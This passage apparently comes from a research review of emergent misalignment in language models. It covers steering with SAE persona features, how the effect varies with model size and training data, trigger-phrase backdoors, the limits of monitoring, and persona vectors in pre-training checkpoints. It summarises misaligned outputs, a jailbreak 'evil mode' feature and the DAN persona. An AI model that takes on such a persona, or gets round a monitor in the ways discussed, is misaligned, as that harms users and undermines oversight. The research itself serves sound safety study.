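A similar result appears in the outputs of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned one copy on a mixture of bad data from four domains and another on a harmless mixture of the same size. The bad data raised the log-probability of a set of prewritten misaligned answers by 128.2, and the harmless data raised it by 115.2, about 90% as much. But a grader reading the models' own answers marked 26.9% as misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data. The log-probability of prewritten good answers also rose, which suggests that most of the change had little to do with misalignment.

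To be informative, a rise in a persona feature therefore has to exceed the rise after harmless training on the same subject.

### Four models from 7 to 27 billion parameters

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two of Google's Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. For each harmful version, they trained a harmless one on good answers in the same field. They then measured each feature's average activation in both versions over the 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. A feature's activation shift is its average in the harmful version minus its average in the harmless one, so a feature that rises equally in both has a shift of zero.

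The harmful versions gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time. The harmless ones never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240. Most of the 200 features that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens. Among the others, the same groups appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. As in GPT-4o, strengthening a feature that had fallen could reduce misalignment. Strengthening one for the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 22.92% to 1.67%.

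Vetter and colleagues then chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment and steered aligned models with them. For each feature, they report the highest misalignment rate within Wang and colleagues' 10% limit on incoherent answers. Twenty-five of the features (20%) produced misaligned answers. A Gemma 3 27B feature for attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode had by far the strongest effect. Steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 62.08%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, but it sometimes added that they were hypothetical, so some of the 62% may be closer to role-play than to advice presented as sincere.

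To test whether steering with any feature at a high enough strength would also produce misalignment, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the 200 that had risen most. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. For the features they had chosen by description, the averages were 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%. The content of a feature evidently matters, and a large rise is not enough. They give no such baseline for Gemma 3 27B, which produced the most striking result.

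None of the models showed a correlation between a feature's activation shift and its steering effect. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in all three fields, yet steering with it reached only 10.42%. The Gemma 3 feature that reached 62.08% ranked between 87th and 120th. Another Gemma 3 feature, for text advocating lethal force, became less active after training on bad security advice, yet steering with it still produced 12.5%. As in GPT-4o, the size of the rise in a feature's activation poorly predicts its steering effect.

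Three of the four Llama features that worked were also among the ten that Arditi and Chen had picked. Both groups used the same SAEs, so the agreement shows that their selection methods converge, but not that another dictionary would contain the same features. The features' descriptions are also an imperfect guide to their strength. Of these three, the evil "DAN" persona was the weakest, at 7.08%, while the grandiose self-praise feature reached 24.58%.

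| Model | Misalignment after fine-tuning | Layer steered | Features in the SAE | Features that worked | Best rate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7–26.7% | 15 of 28 | 131,000 | 5 of 25 | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9–27.1% | 11 of 32 | 131,000 | 4 of 33 | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 20 of 42 | 131,000 | 7 of 39 | about 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 31 of 62 | 262,000 | 9 of 29 | 62.1% |

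The last column rises with every step in size, but this is not good evidence that persona features grow stronger in larger models. The rate more than doubles between 7 and 9 billion parameters, a very small difference in size, so something else must be responsible for much of the increase. The models come from three developers. Arditi and Chen trained the SAEs for Qwen and Llama, and Google DeepMind trained those for Gemma. Vetter and colleagues also tried different numbers of features in each model, and the best of 39 will tend to beat the best of 25. The share of features that worked does not rise consistently with size, at 20%, 12%, 18% and 31%. With only one model above 9 billion parameters, the table cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of being Gemma 3.

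Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect advice and found almost no misalignment. But they used different data, and their grader counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A fair test of the effect of model size would need several models from one family, SAEs trained the same way, and steering strengths scaled to each model's typical activations.

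### One direction for many kinds of bad data

A useful monitor would respond to any kind of bad data, including kinds its designers never tried. Soligo, Turner and colleagues gave some reason for optimism in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took one difference-of-means direction from each of several misaligned models, rather than using an SAE. According to Nadaf, the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one of these directions at every layer cut a model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced misalignment by 90% in one case and 78% in another.

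All of these were fine-tunes of one released model. They show convergence between datasets, which is a different claim from convergence between models.

The convergence also seems to depend on the format of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted such directions from the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct after training it on bad advice and on insecure code. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo and colleagues would predict. The similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04, so they were essentially unrelated. In a Qwen model, rewriting the bad medical advice as code lowered the similarity to 0.46.

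Removing the wrong misalignment direction can make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. The rate fell to 1.30% when Li and colleagues removed that model's own misalignment direction, but rose to 15.28% when they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model. A monitor calibrated on bad advice could thus miss a model that became misaligned through training on insecure code.

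Nadaf's results, which cover code, seem to favor a single structure more. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral instruction, then ran the same text through the model twice, after instructions that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped across medicine, finance, sports and code far more than expected by chance (0.513 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score 0.00078).

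Both findings can be true. A model may represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in similar ways, while training on insecure code still shifts its activations somewhere else. The studies used different models, though, so this explanation is only a guess.

### What a direction can predict if every model has it

If steering along a direction makes an aligned model misbehave, that direction must already be meaningful in the model, because the later layers respond to it. Steering with the SAE features has this effect in Llama, Qwen and both Gemma models, as steering with the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o. Nadaf points out that Soligo and colleagues' evidence is less direct, because they built their directions from models that were already misaligned.

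Nadaf avoids the problem by determining the persona directions before any bad fine-tuning. Adding them at increasing strengths to the model without that fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The result comes from one author and one model, but it is the cleanest demonstration here that the directions do not depend on bad fine-tuning. It does not show when they formed, because the model had already been through its developer's chat training.

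Suppose a developer has 100 fine-tuned models, ten of which will misbehave, and checks each one for a steerable villain direction. If all 100 have it, the check flags all 100, and the chance that a flagged model will misbehave is still 10%. In general, finding a sign multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the ratio of the sign's frequency among bad models to its frequency among good ones, which is 1 in this case.

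We should expect most capable models to have such a direction, because a model needs some internal representation of villains to write a convincing one in a novel or to recognize a manipulative message. The studies above cover only a handful of models, none smaller than 7 billion parameters, so very small models might still lack it. Checking whether the direction exists could help show what those models can represent, but it would not help a developer choose between two fine-tunes of the same 8-billion-parameter model, because both have it.

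A more promising measure is how active the feature is on ordinary prompts, compared with a harmless fine-tune. The activity of the features that Arditi and Chen picked rose more after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. But the choice of prompts matters. Li and colleagues ran misaligned models on 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations and found that the answers were most evil on prompts whose activations in the original model were closest to those of the training questions. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

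Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. Their evidence counts against a persona that activates equally on all prompts, but it is also consistent with one that some prompts activate more than others. Their distance measure cannot replace a persona feature as a warning, because it is computed from the training questions alone and would give the same value whether the answers were good or bad. If the data are bad, it can predict where misalignment will appear. For monitoring, their results suggest measuring the persona feature on prompts close to the fine-tuning data, where it should change most.

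A model might misbehave only on certain prompts. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. Without the trigger, the models' outputs showed the malicious trait at close to the normal level. If the persona feature's activation is also close to normal on prompts without the trigger, measuring it on those prompts won't show that the model has learned the malicious behavior.

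The other candidate is the size of the push needed to make a model misbehave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned answers begin when the projection onto the villain direction reaches 5. A clean model with a projection of 2 and a lightly contaminated fine-tune with a projection of 4 both give no bad answers unaided, but the clean model needs a push of 3 and the fine-tune needs a push of only 1. The push could also reveal a change that the projection misses. For example, if fine-tuning lowered the threshold from 5 to 3 and left the projection at 2, the push needed would fall from 3 to 1.

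Nadaf used a similar measure after editing a model's weights to remove the persona directions. The smallest dose at which misaligned answers became clearly more probable was 0.15, the same as before the edit, which suggests that the edit had not removed the tendency to give such answers. None of these studies measured the dose across fine-tunes with a rising share of bad data, which would be needed to identify a precursor.

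Such a comparison would be simplest among fine-tunes of a single model, because raw steering strengths are not comparable across models. Vetter and colleagues needed strengths of 2 to 4 in Llama and 4,500 to 8,000 in Gemma 3 27B. This difference reflects the scale of each model's activations and is not evidence that either model is safer.

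## How model size affects whether emergent misalignment appears

All four open models in the previous comparisons, which have 7 to 27 billion parameters, contain features that can steer them into misaligned answers. Developers who want to use such features in a small model to predict misalignment in a larger one need to know whether the misaligned behavior depends on size. One study finds consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while another produces it in a model with half a billion.

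### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Their abstract gives 8 billion parameters as the smallest size, but their results include Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion.

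Their test consists of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, violence and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun. Each model completes every sentence three times, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The subtraction removes any damage that training on code would do whether or not the code was secure.

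Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models twice, with different random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
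| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | +0.07 | no result |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs, and these are the "2 of 12" that Schreiber and Goldstein report. Three others did so in one run. GPT-4o had a difference of +2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the difference was 0.67 (p = 0.012), and the smallest models had differences close to zero. The insecure copy of GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.97 points better on average, but neither run was significant.

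The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than it appears from the "2 of 12" count. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed being the third consistent case because its first run had a p-value of 0.051. Its average difference, 1.53, is also larger than the 1.12 of Qwen3-235B, a model more than three times its size. The other 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had an average difference of almost exactly zero, so two models of the same size can differ by more than many models of different sizes do.

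The correlation also depends heavily on the four largest models. Recomputing it from each model's average gives about 0.8 for all 13 models, somewhat above the published figure, but only about 0.3 for the nine below 200 billion parameters. With so few models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily be chance. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few large models may be responsible for the result, and that the apparent effect of size may instead reflect differences between model families.

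Even the model sizes are open to dispute. The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Counting only the parameters in use would rank both models below the 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

### Smaller models that do become misaligned

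Turner, Soligo and colleagues report very different results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and reached a 40% misalignment rate in a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports instead of insecure code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that these models became misaligned more often than those trained on insecure code.

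Larger models still seem to have shown more misalignment in Turner and colleagues' experiments, according to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the 2026 *Nature* version of Betley and colleagues' original work. Model family mattered too. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports rates below 10% for all the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on the extreme-sports data.

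*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) provides the clearest comparison within one model family. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B between 0% and 9%. Two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend, but this comparison avoids the usual problem of the larger model coming from a different developer.

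OpenAI's models show a similar pattern after training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, almost none in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. OpenAI hasn't published these models' sizes, and the models also differ in age and ability, so these results are better evidence about capability than about parameter counts.

Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) reports the main result in the other direction. Among models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.63 (p = 0.07), which Schreiber and Goldstein interpret as larger models being less misaligned. They also calculate that the study had only a 49% chance of detecting a real effect. Misalignment was rare in all of its models, which leaves little variation for size to explain. The result doesn't support a smooth increase in misalignment with size over this range,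 but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant either.

In the four models that Vetter and colleagues trained, the relationship between size and misalignment varied with the training data. After training on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose with each increase in model size, from 20.7% in Qwen2.5-7B to 35.0% in Gemma 3 27B. After training on bad security advice, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B tied at 27.1%.

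These results make it likely that larger models are often more susceptible to the same bad data. They don't support the idea that models below a certain size are safe.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in training data probably explain most of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues found the same contrast in a single model. Qwen3-32B became misaligned after training on bad advice but gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code. A study that uses only code can therefore miss a vulnerability that bad advice would reveal.

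On the medical data, size affected how misaligned the models became, not whether they became misaligned. The correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90, but the test may account for some of that. Training on reckless medical advice teaches a model to disregard people's safety, which one of the test's eight categories covers directly. If larger models learn the medical task more thoroughly, they could score worse on the sentences in that category without generalizing any further than small models do.

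The format of the data matters as well as the subject. Li and colleagues rewrote training examples without changing what they taught. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation and gets a bad answer. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function, and the function returns the same bad answer. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. All the models in the study had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, so small size can't explain the drop. Li and colleagues suggest that advice transfers more readily because it looks more like the open-ended questions in the test.

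The studies also differed in how often they updated their models during training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,400 examples, using each once, and so did Vetter and colleagues. But Schreiber and Goldstein updated the model after every 128 examples, for a total of 43 updates, while Vetter and colleagues updated it after every 16, for about 338, which gave it more opportunity to change. Even with many updates, insecure code doesn't effectively cause misalignment in every model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on it for 375 updates, and 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for a control trained on the same code presented as material for a security course.

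The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is harder to rule out. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate rate for each model using a standard rule of thumb. When they reduced GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default, its difference fell from 2.38 to 0.56, although the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This drop is larger than the gap between most pairs of models in their table, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from the learning rates.

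Graders add further variation. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, while Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training and found a rate of 7.5% on the same questions. Because two attempts at the same experiment differed by a factor of almost three, models should not be ranked by rates from different papers. Within their own data, Schreiber and Goldstein classified the same model runs as misaligned whether they compared average scores or the share of answers scoring below 3.

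Whether incoherent answers are counted can change how model sizes compare. Betley and colleagues exclude these answers before calculating the rate, whereas Vetter and colleagues' percentages appear to be shares of all 240 answers. After training on bad security advice, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B each gave 65 misaligned answers, or 27.1%, but 43 of Llama's answers were incoherent, compared with 9 of Gemma's. If incoherent answers were excluded, the rates would be 33% for Llama and 28% for Gemma, and the smaller model would look more susceptible.

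Low misalignment rates also need to be compared with a harmless control before they can be attributed to malicious data. *Position* describes fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences. Afterwards, 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned when the preferences were aesthetic, and 4.5% when they were scatological. A rate of 5% in a small model trained on insecure code may therefore have nothing to do with the vulnerabilities in the code.

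### Whether overtraining explains the behavior

Schreiber and Goldstein believe that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task. They call this overtraining, though the whole run goes through the examples only once. Their main evidence is that the models had learned most of the coding task before misalignment appeared. GPT-4o's improvement at a lower learning rate also fits this explanation.

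If they are right, part of the correlation with size may reflect how quickly models learn the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, which left most of the run for other changes. A small model that learned more slowly would have less time for those changes, and might become misaligned with further training. This would weaken the case for a capacity threshold, because every model was trained for the same number of steps, regardless of when it learned the task.

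There is some evidence that further training would not be enough to make a small model misaligned. When Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code for more than one pass through the data, the model's probability of choosing a misaligned answer leveled off. They didn't run this test across a range of model sizes, so a small model might behave differently.

The medical results are a more serious problem for the overtraining explanation. In those experiments, misalignment appeared early, and stopping before it did always meant giving up more than 10% of the progress on the training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between medical advice and their test questions. They may be right, but overtraining would then explain only what happens with insecure code, and the small models that become misaligned mostly do so after training on bad advice.

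Stopping training early may also hide misaligned behavior without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein took a copy of Qwen3-235B from before misalignment appeared and gave it system prompts telling it to be malicious or evil, or to write insecure code. It gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure copy's 21% to 27%. Under the "evil" prompt, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 45% of the time, much closer to the secure copy's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. So in Qwen3-235B, much of the change had happened before misalignment showed in ordinary answers. Schreiber and Goldstein did not run this test on the small models, so a difference near zero can't show that insecure code left those models unchanged.

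### The same model with features and without the behavior

Evidence on features and behavior overlaps most in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vetter and colleagues steered this model into misaligned answers with a single persona feature. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, insecure code lowered its alignment score by only about 0.2 points out of 10 compared with secure code, and neither run showed a significant effect. Bad medical advice, however, misaligned the model in both studies.

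Bad security advice also produced emergent misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' study. Insecure code involves security too, so a model of this size can evidently generalize from bad security content when it comes as advice. Differences in training between the studies could contribute to the contrast between code and advice, but Li and colleagues' results make the format a plausible reason for it.

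This comparison supports only the claim that a model can contain a feature capable of producing misaligned answers and still not give such answers after training on a dataset that misaligns larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has a misaligned persona, so the lack of one can't explain why training on insecure code doesn't misalign it.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the small model doesn't become misaligned because it would have to infer a malicious intention behind the insecure code, which would be advanced reasoning for a weak model. The intention is easier to recognize in harmful advice to a patient. On this view, small and large models both have a villain persona, but larger models are better at connecting vulnerable code with it. Researchers could test this by measuring, before any fine-tuning, how much more active persona features are when models of different sizes read insecure code than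 when they read secure code. If the explanation is right, the difference should grow with model size.

The comparison for Llama-3.1-8B comes from separate studies with different graders, questions and training settings. Neither study examined the persona features after training this model on insecure code, which would be the most useful measurement. If the features stayed at their usual level, their activity would match the model's behavior. If they rose a little while the answers stayed aligned, they might be a precursor, and the next test would be whether more training or a larger model produced misaligned answers. A large rise without misaligned answers would suggest that feature activity is a poor guide to behavior. The SAEs and the model are public, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run.

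Training on insecure code may still have changed the model's behavior. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became significantly worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It is therefore safer to say that insecure code had no detectable effect on their alignment test than that it had no effect.

Nadaf found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-14B. Persona directions could steer the model strongly, but fine-tuning on insecure code made it no more misaligned than fine-tuning on the educational control did. This extends the finding to a second model family, and the evidence for the feature and the behavior comes from the same study rather than from different papers. It doesn't show how the contrast changes with model size.

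No published study appears to measure both persona features and misalignment rates across several sizes of one model family. Vetter and colleagues come closest. They measured both in four models, but any two of the four differ in more than size, and even the two Gemma models belong to different generations. Turner and colleagues have published fine-tuned models that other researchers can use, as Nadaf did. Persona vectors would be the easiest way to measure the features in those models.

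## When persona directions form during pre-training

Nadaf found persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B that did not depend on bad fine-tuning, but the model had already been through its developer's chat training. To determine more precisely when such directions form, researchers need checkpoints from pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Most developers keep these checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for OLMo-3-7B. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used them to trace directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior. For three of the four traits, they could extract a working direction after 0.22% of pre-training.

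### Extracting a persona from a model that cannot chat

Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to the end of the run at 6.1 trillion, with 12 of them in the first 7% of training. A base model only continues text and has not learned to follow a system prompt, so they described a character called Alex, who either wants to cause harm or has a strong sense of ethics. The model then continued a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations made 100 combinations for each trait. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't fit the description, and the persona vector is the usual difference of means over the rest.

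To steer a model with the vector v, they add it to the residual stream h at one layer:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer in the steered model, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the average activation.

The scaling by μ is necessary because the typical length of activations changes greatly during pre-training, especially near the start. In an invented example, the average length is 8 at an early checkpoint and 40 at a late one. A fixed push of length 5 would be 63% of the average length at the early checkpoint and 13% at the late one, so the early model would seem much easier to steer. With c = 0.5, the pushes have lengths of 4 and 20, which are both half the average activation length at their checkpoints.

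They then give the model 20 new situations without describing Alex's character, and sample ten continuations of each. The steering effect is the average trait score (0 to 100) with steering minus the average without it.

### What the earliest vectors can steer

After 4.2 billion tokens of pre-training, the model could not write coherently enough to yield a vector. At 8.4 billion, it could write coherently about the evil Alex but did not portray him as evil. At 12.6 billion, vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all worked. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect at the five checkpoints where the researchers tried them. Vectors built after shuffling the labels on the continuations also had almost no effect.

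The steered text is crude but recognizable. After 21 billion tokens of pre-training, the model continued a sentence about how Alex deals with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote that he would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that evil "saturates" by about 12 billion tokens, but in their own figures this happens slightly later. The effect was 9.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens and 20.4 at 29.4 billion, then fluctuated between 10 and 20 with no clear trend. The effect for impoliteness kept growing for most of the run. Humor barely emerged, with an effect of 5.3 points at the end of pre-training. They suggest that humor requires more language skill than the model had acquired. But they steered toward humor with c = 0.3 rather than 0.5, to keep the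 text coherent, and the weaker steering may account for some of the difference.

The vectors changed direction as training continued, mostly early on. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pre-training, though this is well above chance. For evil, the continuations also came to show more cruelty for its own sake. However, even at a single checkpoint, evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another, and each could steer the model's output in the other formats. A similarity of 0.3 across nearly all of pre-training is therefore a smaller change than it may seem.

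A harder test is whether an early vector can steer the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that it can. The size of the effect depends heavily on the trait:

| Trait | Earliest vector, steering its own checkpoint | Final base vector, steering its own checkpoint | Earliest vector, steering the chat model | Final base vector, steering the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
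| Evil | +9.7 | +16.5 | +0.1 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 | +16.2 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +16.9 | +38.1 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +1.2 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The earliest vectors were extracted after 12.6 billion tokens of pre-training for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, and after 21 billion for humor. The earliest evil vector raises the chat model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but makes no practical difference. Only the sycophancy vector has a useful effect on the chat model from the start. Impoliteness vectors have no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, roughly halfway through pre-training. The evidence that directions survive chat training is much stronger for those from late pre-training than for those from its first fraction of a percent.

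### How post-training changes the response

The Allen Institute turned the base model into a chat model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model after each post-training stage with the same vector from the end of pre-training. The effect for evil was 24.0 points after supervised fine-tuning, 12.6 after DPO and 11.3 after reinforcement learning. The effects for impoliteness and humor also fell by about half at the DPO stage, while the effect for sycophancy fell by a fifth. They conclude that DPO causes most of the suppression.

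This seems right for evil, since supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the effect at all. It is less certain for impoliteness, where the effect fell from 38.1 points in the base model to 20.0 after supervised fine-tuning, even though the researchers steered more strongly. A new impoliteness vector extracted after supervised fine-tuning had no significant effect, whereas one extracted after DPO did. The comparison with the base model is loose, because the chat models answered questions in their chat format while the base model continued sentences about Alex.

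"Suppression" here means that the same amount of steering produces less of the trait. This does not show how active the direction is without steering.

The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pre-training. Evil and impoliteness vectors already worked there, and a sycophancy vector first had a significant effect at 630 billion. The replication makes it less likely that the OLMo-3 results are specific to that model, but it can't confirm the very early onset, because Apertus's first checkpoint is 17 times later in tokens. Evil vectors again transferred poorly to the chat version, where even the one from the end of pre-training added only 4.5 points.

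### Whether the direction comes before the behavior

The method can't find a direction until the model can show the trait. Building an evil vector requires a checkpoint that can write coherent, evil text about Alex when prompted to. The method therefore guarantees that the direction and the ability appear at the same checkpoint in OLMo-3. The direction may have formed earlier, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out, but their experiment would not detect it.

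Unprompted evil behavior appears later than the direction, if it appears at all. Without steering, the finished base model had an average evil score of about 1.5 out of 100 on neutral prompts. So the direction was available in a model that almost never showed evil behavior unprompted, and it remained available through chat training. As with the open chat models, a developer can't use the direction's presence alone to predict which models will misbehave.

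To test more fairly whether a persona direction forms before the model can write that persona, researchers could run the same human-written passages about villains and kind people through every checkpoint and take the difference in mean activations between the two groups. This would not require the checkpoints to write anything. Researchers would need a control, because even an untrained network produces different activations for different words. If a direction from a checkpoint that could not yet write a villain on request could steer a later checkpoint, the direction would have formed before the ability to write the persona.

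Probes also provide evidence that post-training reuses existing representations. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion reach the same AUROC in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions. This is evidence only that emotion information is readable in both. Because the comparison uses finished models, it doesn't show when during pre-training the information became readable.

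Differences that arise in pre-training can also stay hidden until later. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pre-training with a method meant to instill a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pre-training, the two models scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a test of values, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared only after a further stage of training that tied the persona to the assistant. The base models were tested in plain text, which may have made the test less sensitive. These scores are based only on the models' answers. Examining the same checkpoints for a persona direction could show whether it differs before the answers do.

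### Which documents activate the features

If persona features form in pre-training, some of the pre-training text must have shaped them. Vetter and colleagues looked for that text using the SAE features that had produced misaligned answers in the four open models they studied. The models' developers have not released their training data, so the researchers instead used one million web pages from Dolma 3, the open corpus behind OLMo-3, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over all the tokens on a page.

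Many of the top 1,000 pages for each feature came from blogs, opinion posts and fan sites about fictional characters. Some features were most active on villains and dark role-play, and others on domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse. The pages for the sarcasm features covered very different topics but shared a mocking tone. A filter that removed pages about villains would probably leave much of this material.

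High activation on a page doesn't prove that pages like it created the feature. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to test this directly by training models with and without such pages. Instead, they fine-tuned each chat model on the 1,000 raw pages that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, which at least shows that training on the pages moves the model in the expected direction.

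However, training on the pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Vetter and colleagues took the pages for three features, removed web clutter, and gave each page a matching user question. The most misaligned run on these pairs produced 4.58% misaligned answers, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers using each page only as inspiration. Training Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs produced 10.42% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Training Gemma 2 on pairs derived from the Gemma 3 feature produced a similar misalignment rate of 10.83%.

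Part of this effect comes from the question-and-answer format or the model-written style. Synthetic pairs inspired by random web pages produced 3.96% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 at the same learning rate. The higher rate of 10.42% with villainous content suggests that the content matters too. We can't yet separate format from style because nobody has tested harmful question-and-answer pairs written by people on the same subjects.

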